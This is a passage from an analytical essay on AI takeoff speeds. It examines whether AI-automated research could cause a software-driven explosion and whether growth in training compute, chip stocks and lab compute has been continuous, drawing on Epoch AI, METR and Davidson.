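These dates depend on spending plans that can change quickly, and on guesses about which chips OpenAI's money will buy. They depend even more on leaving researchers out of the second equation, which means that a million AI systems working on algorithms would contribute nothing without more compute for experiments. The authors acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms without needing more hardware. They offer the model as a guide only as long as no such process has begun.

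An appendix sketches a version that includes human researchers. Its main result still holds if the number of researchers and the amount of compute grow at similar rates. That is plausible for human researchers, since the same investment pays for both. It is much less plausible for AI researchers, because a company can multiply their work by improving the software they run on.

### Continuous but fast

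Takeoff can be quick even in a model centred on compute. In the model from Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. Rising investment, better chips and better algorithms all increase effective compute, and chips and algorithms improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. Davidson's central estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to AI that could do all of them.

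Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do every task as to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grew 27-fold a year, as in the earlier worked example, AI would cross that gap in ln 10,000 / ln 27 ≈ 2.8 years. If help from AI doubled the exponential growth rate, it would take 1.4 years. Progress in this model is continuous, because capability passes through every level on the way, but three years is less time than many governments need to pass and enforce a major law.

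The 2023 model still includes growth in hardware. A more radical possibility is that AI researchers keep raising algorithmic efficiency while compute hardly grows. Capability would then rise without much growth in compute, just when Ngo's argument relies on the link between the two.

### The ratio r and its threshold

Whether software could keep improving itself depends in many models on a number called r, which describes how quickly returns to algorithmic research diminish. Davidson says a common way to estimate it is

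r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of inputs to AI research).

The value of r is 1 if efficiency doubles each time research inputs double, and 2 if efficiency quadruples. The ratio λ/β in the Whitfill model is the same kind of quantity, but with experiment compute as the only input.

The threshold is r = 1. If AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling algorithmic efficiency let those chips do twice as much research, each improvement would speed up the search for the next one, but the next one would also take more work to find. When r is above 1, the first effect is stronger. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took four months and the speed of research were proportional to the amount of AI labour.

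| r | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 4 months | 2.8 months | 2 months | 1.4 months |

With an r of 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite in under 14 months, so something left out of the calculation would have to stop it. With an r of 0.5, efficiency still rises, but more and more slowly.

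The table omits experiment compute, among other things. Suppose that efficiency has grown sixfold a year while research labour and experiment compute have each grown threefold. Then r is ln 6 / ln 3 ≈ 1.6, well above the threshold. But if labour accounts for only 55% of the effect of those inputs, and compute stops growing, the relevant figure is 0.55 × 1.6 ≈ 0.9, which is below the threshold, and the explosion dies out.

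People who expect an explosion can reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that many experiments need, so researchers could run more of them on a fixed stock of chips. This is true of small trials meant to reach a given level of performance, but less true when researchers need to find out how a method behaves in a very large training run.

### Davidson's correction for growing compute

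Another problem with estimates of r is that past efficiency gains came while training runs were growing. The history of the Transformer suggests that some of those gains would have been much smaller at constant scale. Davidson worked through an example with hypothetical figures in November 2026.

A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and better algorithms. With the 2025 algorithms, an equally good model would have needed 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency therefore seems to have risen by a factor of 10^26 / (3 × 10^25) ≈ 3.3.

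If compute had stayed fixed, the company could have used the 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP. That run would have produced a weaker model, which the 2025 algorithms could have matched with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. So the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold. The rest of the apparent gain came from applying the new algorithms at a larger scale.

On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 2.5 is about three-quarters of a gain of 3.3, so the correction reduces r by about a quarter. An original estimate of 1.5 becomes 1.1, so an explosion remains possible, but an estimate of 1.2 becomes 0.9, which is below the threshold.

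Davidson still expects the real correction to be small, and he wants companies to publish how their new algorithms perform with the previous generation's compute. Those figures would settle this question, but not how much the compute used for experiments matters.

### METR's study of Anthropic

By 2026, AI was doing enough of the research at Anthropic that METR studied how it affected the pace of progress. METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they conducted about 15 interviews and saw unreleased models' benchmark scores, past measurements of algorithmic efficiency, figures for training compute and headcount, and surveys of how much AI helped each team. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* adds that METR takes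 no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material. Readers can see what METR concluded and how confident it was, but they can't check most of its reasons.

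METR judges that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models around twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers "well-specified tasks", where it is clear what counts as success. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Thezvi, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) report other estimates of the speed-up that vary in a similar range.

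| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
| Growth of AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

METR's AECI estimate is higher than the system card's because it includes newer, unreleased models. The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny says METR considered two explanations, that the index may have understated the strength of Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Infobae also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

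METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but stresses how uncertain that share is. It thinks other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Staff mostly described AI as an assistant that made few contributions entirely by itself. In informal polls, some employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because employees had given them little thought and because faster employees do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

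The acceleration seems real, since nearly all the estimates, including Anthropic's own, are well above 1. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July. The 80% share is much less certain, because outsiders have little basis for it besides METR's judgement.

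If METR is broadly right, compute can't be the only input to algorithmic progress. Suppose again that effective compute used to grow 27-fold a year, 4.5-fold from training compute and sixfold from efficiency. At double that pace, it would grow 27² = 729-fold a year. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so efficiency would have to rise 729 / 4.5 = 162-fold a year, which on a logarithmic scale is 2.8 times its former pace. In the Whitfill model, efficiency can only sustain that acceleration if the growth of experiment compute speeds up by the same factor. If experiment compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year, it would now have to grow about 70-fold a year.

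No company is likely to have managed that for long. Anthropic could have progressed faster for some months by moving chips from other uses to experiments, but the effect would have faded as ideas got harder to find. The more natural explanation is that research labour matters too, and that AI has supplied much more of it.

### How far labour can replace compute

Researchers often combine the two inputs in a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

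research speed ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour includes work by people and by AI. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour makes research 10^0.55 ≈ 3.5 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5 times as much labour. Labour can therefore replace compute, but it takes a lot of labour to do so. The exponents are assumed rather than measured, and differing views about them account for much of the disagreement over software explosions.

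Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the labour side from public information (Kwa, 2026). Kwa started with Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI has not helped with the other half, their uplift under a standard economic model is 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, research would then be 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8 times as fast with the same compute.

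Kwa acknowledges that lines of code are a poor measure of research. AI makes it easy to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before, and in an earlier METR experiment, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of work. With that correction, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more cautious model puts the uplift at about 2. His central estimate was about 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. In July he wrote that research could reach double speed in the next year or so. By November METR thought that Anthropic's overall progress had probably doubled in speed already, which is harder than doubling the speed of research because overall progress also depends on training compute.

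Cotra worked backwards from METR's result. If capability improves twice as fast with no extra growth in training compute, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of that, or about four to nine times. Since faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she thinks the uplift may need to be around ten by now. Anthropic's staff reported a similar figure, but they answered so casually that it is only weak support for her estimate.

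The calculations by Kwa and Cotra treat compute as fixed while labour grows. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers have become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute. Researchers without compute can't find out which of their ideas work. Suppose that AI doubles labour and the company also doubles its research compute. Greenblatt's formula then gives 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2, so research doubles in speed with an uplift of only two. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions would attribute 44% to AI labour, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share of the acceleration is below half once one counts the added compute.

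METR's confidence about training compute does not settle this dispute, because a laboratory can expand its experiments without making its training runs grow any faster. Labour and compute are also no longer clearly separate, because AI systems that do research run on chips. Each laboratory must divide its chips between the AI that thinks up experiments and the experiments themselves. Buying more chips increases both. Better algorithms increase the amount of AI labour even when the number of chips stays the same, so they could weaken the connection between compute and progress.

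If AI systems suddenly became better at research, capability would still improve gradually. By Greenblatt's formula, if a new model doubled a laboratory's research labour overnight, algorithms would begin to improve 46% faster, but no existing model would become more capable that day. A large gain in capability would have to build up over months of faster research.

The formula may overstate the effect of extra labour when labour grows far more than compute. It implies that a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up research almost 13-fold on the same chips, however many experiments were waiting to run. If testing each promising idea takes at least one large training run, the speedup would level off well below 13-fold. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of experiment compute would significantly hold Anthropic back over the following 12 months, but it was not confident in this view,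 and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

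## How smoothly compute has grown

Ngo's second premise is that the compute available for AI grows fairly continuously. A laboratory can expand its experiments without training any larger model, so the premise is incomplete until we know which compute it refers to. There are at least five candidates:

- the number of operations a dollar buys
- the world's stock of AI chips
- the chips one laboratory can use
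- the operations in the largest training run
- the compute that goes into running finished models.

These quantities affect one another only loosely. Suppose a laboratory uses 5% of its chips for its largest training run and 50% for the next. If both runs take equally long, the second is ten times as large, even though the laboratory hasn't bought any chips. If it then adds those chips to the 40% it already uses to answer customers' questions, its compute for running models more than doubles at once. Neither change adds to the world's stock. A new chip can also double the operations a dollar buys while the stock grows at its usual pace, because most of the stock consists of older chips.

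### The price of computation

The price of computation was falling before anyone trained neural networks on AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips have historically improved by about 30% in performance per dollar each year, doubling every 2.6 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster rate of 49% a year since 2023.

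Even this trend is uneven over short periods. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips.

Cheaper chips also explain only a small part of the growth in training runs. The cost of training a frontier language model has risen 3.5-fold a year, while performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplied together, these imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI measures directly. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from spending. If budgets stopped rising, training compute would grow by only about half each year.

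Chip prices are unlikely to change suddenly because they depend on a large industry with long development times, but the few executives and investors who set a training budget can change their minds within a week.

### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, was the first influential estimate of how fast training runs were growing. It estimated that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of DeepMind's Go program. Doubling every two years would have produced only a sevenfold increase.

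Amodei and Hernandez measured the compute used to train single models because they thought it was most likely to track how powerful the best models are. OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips. Over the next two years, large training runs used 10 to 100, and new methods then let researchers use even more.

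An addendum extended the data back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. AI research funding boomed and collapsed several times during those decades, with little visible effect on the trend. This is good evidence for continuity, at least while researchers' hardware budgets were modest.

The 3.4-month doubling time is now only of historical interest. Within two months of its publication, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that such growth would soon become unaffordable. At that rate, compute grows roughly tenfold a year, so a training run that costs $10 million would cost $10 billion three years later, unless chips get cheaper.

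### Three eras

Four years later, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected compute estimates for 123 notable systems and divided the history of machine learning into three eras.

| Period and systems | Doubling time | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 |
| 2010 to 2022, ordinary systems | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 |
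| Late 2015 to 2022, very large systems | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 |

Sevilla and colleagues largely reproduced OpenAI's result by looking only at the years from AlexNet to AlphaZero, when the doubling time across all their systems was 3.7 months. Growth was slower over the longer period.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" found no noticeable jump in training compute around 2010, but the doubling time fell from 21.3 months to 5.7. Someone who extended the old trend from 2010 to 2022 would have predicted a 108-fold increase, while the new rate gives about a 40 million-fold increase. Compute grew as much in those 12 years as it would have in 45 years at the old rate. Forecasts can therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred thousand even if compute never jumps.

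The large systems that appeared from late 2015 are a better candidate for a jump. Their compute was 100 to 1,000 times above the trend for other systems, or three to five years of growth at a doubling every 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues thought large companies had started to spend far more on a few flagship projects, such as AlphaGo. But they picked out these systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they were not confident that the distinction was real.

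Later data make it look less sharp. In Epoch AI's current list of notable models, the October 2015 version of AlphaGo used 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP, only about a quarter more than a language model from December 2014.

The same list also changes the most famous figure in OpenAI's study, the 300,000-fold increase in compute from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. That increase would put AlphaGo Zero at about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, which is roughly 200 times lower and only about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute. The lower figure probably leaves out the computation used to produce the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself. Producing those games took far more computation than learning from them, because AlphaGo Zero examined many positions before each move.

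Training runs grew very quickly in those years, whichever figure is right. The list shows a 14,000-fold increase from AlexNet to GNMT, Google's translation system of September 2016, or about elevenfold a year.

### The record up close

Epoch AI's headline estimate is that compute for all notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, while the accompanying regression gives 4.7-fold, with a 90% range of 4.3 to 5.2. For frontier language models since 2020, Epoch AI puts growth at about fivefold a year, with a range of four to six. These narrow ranges reflect how precisely we know the average growth rate, but individual models can still lie far from the trend. The regression for all notable models accounts for only 60% of the variation.

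The record for the largest training run has grown in bursts. After GNMT it rose by only about a third in three years, from 6.6 × 10^21 to 8.7 × 10^21 FLOP. Then it rose 36-fold in under nine months, when OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. The pause also appears in older estimates, made before the figure for AlphaGo Zero was revised. Sevilla and colleagues report that Alex Lyzhov used those estimates and found that GPT-3 needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had needed in 2017.

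Developers can increase the compute used in a training run by using more chips, using better chips, or training for longer. The length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training. These factors don't have to grow in step, so the steady growth in total compute is partly luck.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

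Each new GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining to continue the pattern, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a shift towards post-training, which is all training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training. New methods for reasoning models then let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining by doing more post-training.

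For illustration, Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could match its performance, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments, more specialised training data and more time, while competitors were gaining ground. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI's account is plausible, but it is an outsider's inference about decisions OpenAI made in private.

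OpenAI used more compute overall even though its new flagship used less. Its spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

The episode was also part of a longer period in which the largest training runs grew much faster than those behind most of the best models. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Over almost the same period, the record for the largest run rose 24-fold, from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4. Ngo's argument works only if the compute that grows smoothly is also the compute that drives capability. If the largest runs don't produce the best models, we can infer little about capability from their steady growth.

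The shift to post-training also shows how smooth growth in one component can make growth in the total look abrupt. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. Suppose pretraining stays at 100 units and post-training starts at 1. The total rises from 101 to 110 after four months, 200 after eight, and 1,100 after a year. Total training compute looks almost flat at first and then rises sharply, even though post-training grows at a constant rate. Epoch AI expected this rate to last little more than a year, because post-training would soon make up much of the total.

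It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5. This is hard to check because, as IT之家 notes, laboratories usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster in February 2026, which could be due to larger training runs or better methods. Kaplan disclosed that most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute, which is less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5.

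In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Fivefold annual growth would have raised the record to 2.5 × 10^27 by July. Either growth has slowed or someone has done a larger run without disclosing it.

### The world's chips

Epoch AI measures the stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. The stock had tripled in a year.

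Sales of new capacity rose about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At the later rate, a sixfold rise would take about two years. Epoch AI describes the 2023 spike in Nvidia's AI sales as discontinuous.

A single trend line can hide such a change. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, reported that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This figure averages the surge with the slower years. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that new capacity had doubled every nine months since 2024. There are signs of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI says they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

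The current pace is consistent with the growth in corporate spending. Capital expenditure at the largest cloud companies has been rising about 70% a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5.

The stock grows much more smoothly than its components, because each quarter's sales add to everything sold before. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. The additional million was a large jump for one product line but less than 5% of the world's stock.

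Individual sites grow in visible steps. Epoch AI calculates that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. The record rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents to 100,000, then to 200,000 and 300,000 by June 2025. The largest known site now has about 1.5 million.

### One laboratory's chips

OpenAI's record is the clearest because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power grew faster than its electrical capacity because newer chips do more computation with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that its computing power grew about 17-fold in two years.

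OpenAI's compute could grow faster than the world's stock of AI compute because a laboratory with a small share can take over chips that other companies would otherwise have used. Five leading laboratories, including those inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025.

In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic had around 1.2 million at the end of 2025, so the contract added a quarter to its compute without adding any chips to the world's supply. For a laboratory whose compute quadruples every year, that increase equals only about two months of growth.

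Outside estimates of these totals are rough, and chip counts can change. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between 1.0 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. In March 2026, it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using Amazon's own figures, according to its *Changelog*.

### Running the models

Compute used to run finished models has the shortest record and the least reliable trend. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and running models, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

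At Anthropic, by contrast, the share of compute spending that went to serving customers fell. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's total bill for compute and infrastructure rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, from $2.33 billion to $8.95 billion. The cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, while the cost of training, research and internal use rose about fivefold.

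Customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so the slower growth in serving reflects both lower running costs and how Anthropic allocated scarce chips. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all its work, so the compute used for serving could jump within days at the expense of other work, or the reverse.

Operations are also a poor measure of how much work a chip can do when running a model, because memory and the connections between chips often limit its speed. Epoch AI took these limits into account and found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. A smooth curve for operations can therefore hide a much faster increase in the number of AI systems the world's chips can run.

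### How reliable the estimates are

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how outsiders estimate training compute that a developer hasn't published. The best way is to count the operations from the model's size and training data. Another is to multiply the chips' running time by their maximum speed and by the fraction of that speed they reach. For example, training OpenAI's ImageGPT took the equivalent of one V100 chip running for about 2,500 days, and a V100 can perform 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips reached 30% of that speed, the total was 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

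When even these details are missing, researchers sometimes infer compute from benchmark scores. Such estimates can't be evidence that compute predicts performance, and Epoch AI warns analysts to leave them out of studies of that relationship.

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by their 90% ranges. A "confident" estimate may be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31. The estimate for GPT-4 is speculative. Estimates for the most important models are now much less certain than those of Sevilla and colleagues, who compared the results of different estimation methods and expected most of their estimates to be right within a factor of two.

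Reasonable estimates of a model's training compute can differ widely. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, while Mertens and colleagues used a figure about 19 times higher. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that gap equals about two years of growth.

### A test for jumps

To measure a jump in years, we can compare a new record with the trend. If compute grows by a factor g each year, and a run is F times as large as a record set t years earlier, it is ahead of the trend by

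ln F / ln g − t years.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a 20-fold increase takes ln 20 / ln 4.5 ≈ 2.0 years. A training run that uses 20 times the compute of the last record, and arrives one year after it, is therefore about one year early. A run ten years ahead of the trend would need 4.5^10 ≈ 3.4 million times as much compute as the trend predicts.

The table applies this to some of the records in Epoch AI's list.

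| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of last record | Time since last record | Compared with the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN 137B, September 2021 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 5.4 | 3 weeks | 13 months early |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.8 | 8.5 months | 8 months early |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 2.3 | 1 month | 6 months early |
| Grok 3, February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 7.0 | 14 months | 1 month early |
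| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 1.4 | 5 months | 2 months late |

GPT-4 and Grok 3 each beat the previous compute record by a factor of seven or eight, but Grok 3 was almost exactly on trend because the previous record had stood for more than a year. Gemini 1.0 Ultra came only a month after GPT-4 Turbo slightly exceeded GPT-4's record, but measured from GPT-4, it was about two months behind the trend.

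Errors in the estimates don't much change how smooth the growth looks. If GPT-4 used 31 times as much compute as Epoch AI estimates, it came about three years ahead of the trend, and if it used 1/31 as much, it didn't set a compute record.

The test can miss a quick series of smaller steps. Between June and December 2014, successive records raised the compute used in the largest run about 90-fold, which put it two and a half years ahead of the trend, although no single step was more than about a year early.

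A training run ten years' worth of growth beyond Grok 4 would require about 1.7 × 10^33 FLOP. If an H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need some 2,700 years at full speed to complete it. In one year, they could perform about 1,300 times as much computation as Grok 4's training used, which equals less than five years of growth. Training compute could jump by ten years' worth of growth only if the world's supply of chips, or the speed of each chip, jumped as well.

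The threshold looks much less demanding for quantities that grow slowly.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Increase needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 54-fold |
| New AI chip capacity, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9,500-fold |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2023 to 2025 | about 4-fold | 1 million-fold |
| Frontier training runs, since 2020 | about 5-fold | 10 million-fold |

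Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, so a 50-fold jump would have equaled ten years of growth. At the current rate, it equals about two and a half years. Rapid growth therefore makes training compute look more continuous by this measure, because a jump of any given size equals fewer years of growth.

The result also depends on using a logarithmic scale. In plain FLOP, the record rose by 2.9 × 10^25 in the nine months from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Grok 3 raised it by another 3.0 × 10^26 only 14 months later. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken about seven and a half years, so a linear extrapolation would have predicted Grok 3 more than six years too late. The logarithmic scale suits the data better, and capability seems to follow the logarithm of compute, but these records are "fairly continuous" only on that scale.

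Whether compute has grown continuously depends on the quantity, the scale and the threshold. On a logarithmic scale, none of the five quantities has come close to a ten-year jump since 2010, so Ngo's premise holds if AI Impacts' threshold is the right one. With a one-year threshold, the premise fails for the largest training runs and for sales of new chips. The one-year threshold matters more to a government that has to prepare for next year's models.

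## What could make compute jump or stall

Ngo's second premise covers the future as well as the past, and the smooth growth of recent years could end. Idle computing power, a surge in spending, a better chip, a giant cluster or the end of a pause in training could push compute above its trend. Shortages of electricity, chips, memory or money could keep it below its trend.

### Graphics chips around 2012

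A compute overhang is computing power that already exists but is not yet used for AI, so its use could rise suddenly. *Taboo compute overhang* points out that researchers use the term in several ways. Its preferred definition is the extent to which developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* gives an older sense, in which new algorithms make far better use of existing computers. A jump in the first sense requires a decision to use more hardware, while a jump in the second requires the discovery of better algorithms.

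Graphics chips fit both descriptions. They were built to do the same simple arithmetic for many pixels at once, and neural networks need much the same arithmetic. Manufacturers sold these chips to gamers for years while most researchers trained their networks on ordinary processors. In 2007 Nvidia released software that let programmers use its chips for general calculations. Two years later, a Stanford team reported training some networks up to 70 times as fast as on an ordinary dual-core processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet in about six days on two gaming cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for about 15% of images, against 26% for the runner-up.

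Training compute had been doubling every 21 months, so a 70-fold increase equaled almost 11 years of growth. If every large project had switched to graphics chips at once, training compute might have jumped ten years ahead of its trend. But Sevilla and colleagues found no noticeable jump around 2010, only faster growth. The best-funded groups already used many ordinary processors at once, so they had less to gain from switching. A single graphics card also had too little memory for a large network, and researchers needed several more years to learn how to train one network on many chips.

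### The reserves drawn on after 2022

Developers had a much larger reserve to draw on after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares their position with that of the web in the 1990s, when many homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines. Manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and their factories could switch to designs better suited to language models. Vast amounts of text were available digitally, and most office work had moved onto computers, where AI could take it over.

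The largest cloud companies also had room to spend more. They have quadrupled their capital expenditure since GPT-4's release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Second Thoughts estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. That is probably too high, because Epoch AI's rate of 3.3-fold a year gives only about 200-fold by the spring of 2026. On either figure, the growth took more than four years. Much of the reserve was in factories that could make AI chips, and factories can add computing capacity only as fast as they produce chips.

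Spending on compute now has much less room to grow. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output, and says it already takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading the construction. Spending can't rise another hundredfold, because that would take almost everything the world produces.

Leading developers could still take over chips that others use. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they acquired all the rest overnight, their compute would rise five- to sevenfold, which equals 14 to 16 months of growth for a company whose compute quadruples every year. They are more likely to acquire it gradually. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock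 triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five.

### Sudden spending

Compute could jump if a developer decided to spend far more on its next training run. Todd suspects this is partly why Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of schedule. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it is about five times as large. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of text, its training compute rose about fivefold, which is a year's growth for frontier models. If Anthropic also used five times as much text, compute rose 25-fold, or two years' growth. A jump like this brings forward capabilities that would have come later anyway, and Todd doubts Anthropic could keep repeating it.

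A much bigger increase in spending would run into a shortage of chips. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before, and Anthropic was also buying aggressively. The price of renting AI chips had been falling by about 30% a year, but early in 2026 it rose by about 30% in four months. When chips are scarce, extra spending first raises the price and takes chips away from other customers. It adds capacity later, though Epoch AI (2025) found that companies can build gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less. A sudden rise in willingness to spend would therefore probably look like 2023, when sales of AI chips surged and the total stock grew unusually fast for a while.

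### A new kind of chip

Suppose someone invents a chip that performs ten times as many operations per dollar. At the recent improvement rate of 49% a year, that gain would otherwise take nearly six years. Its effect on available compute would depend on how quickly factories could switch to making the chip.

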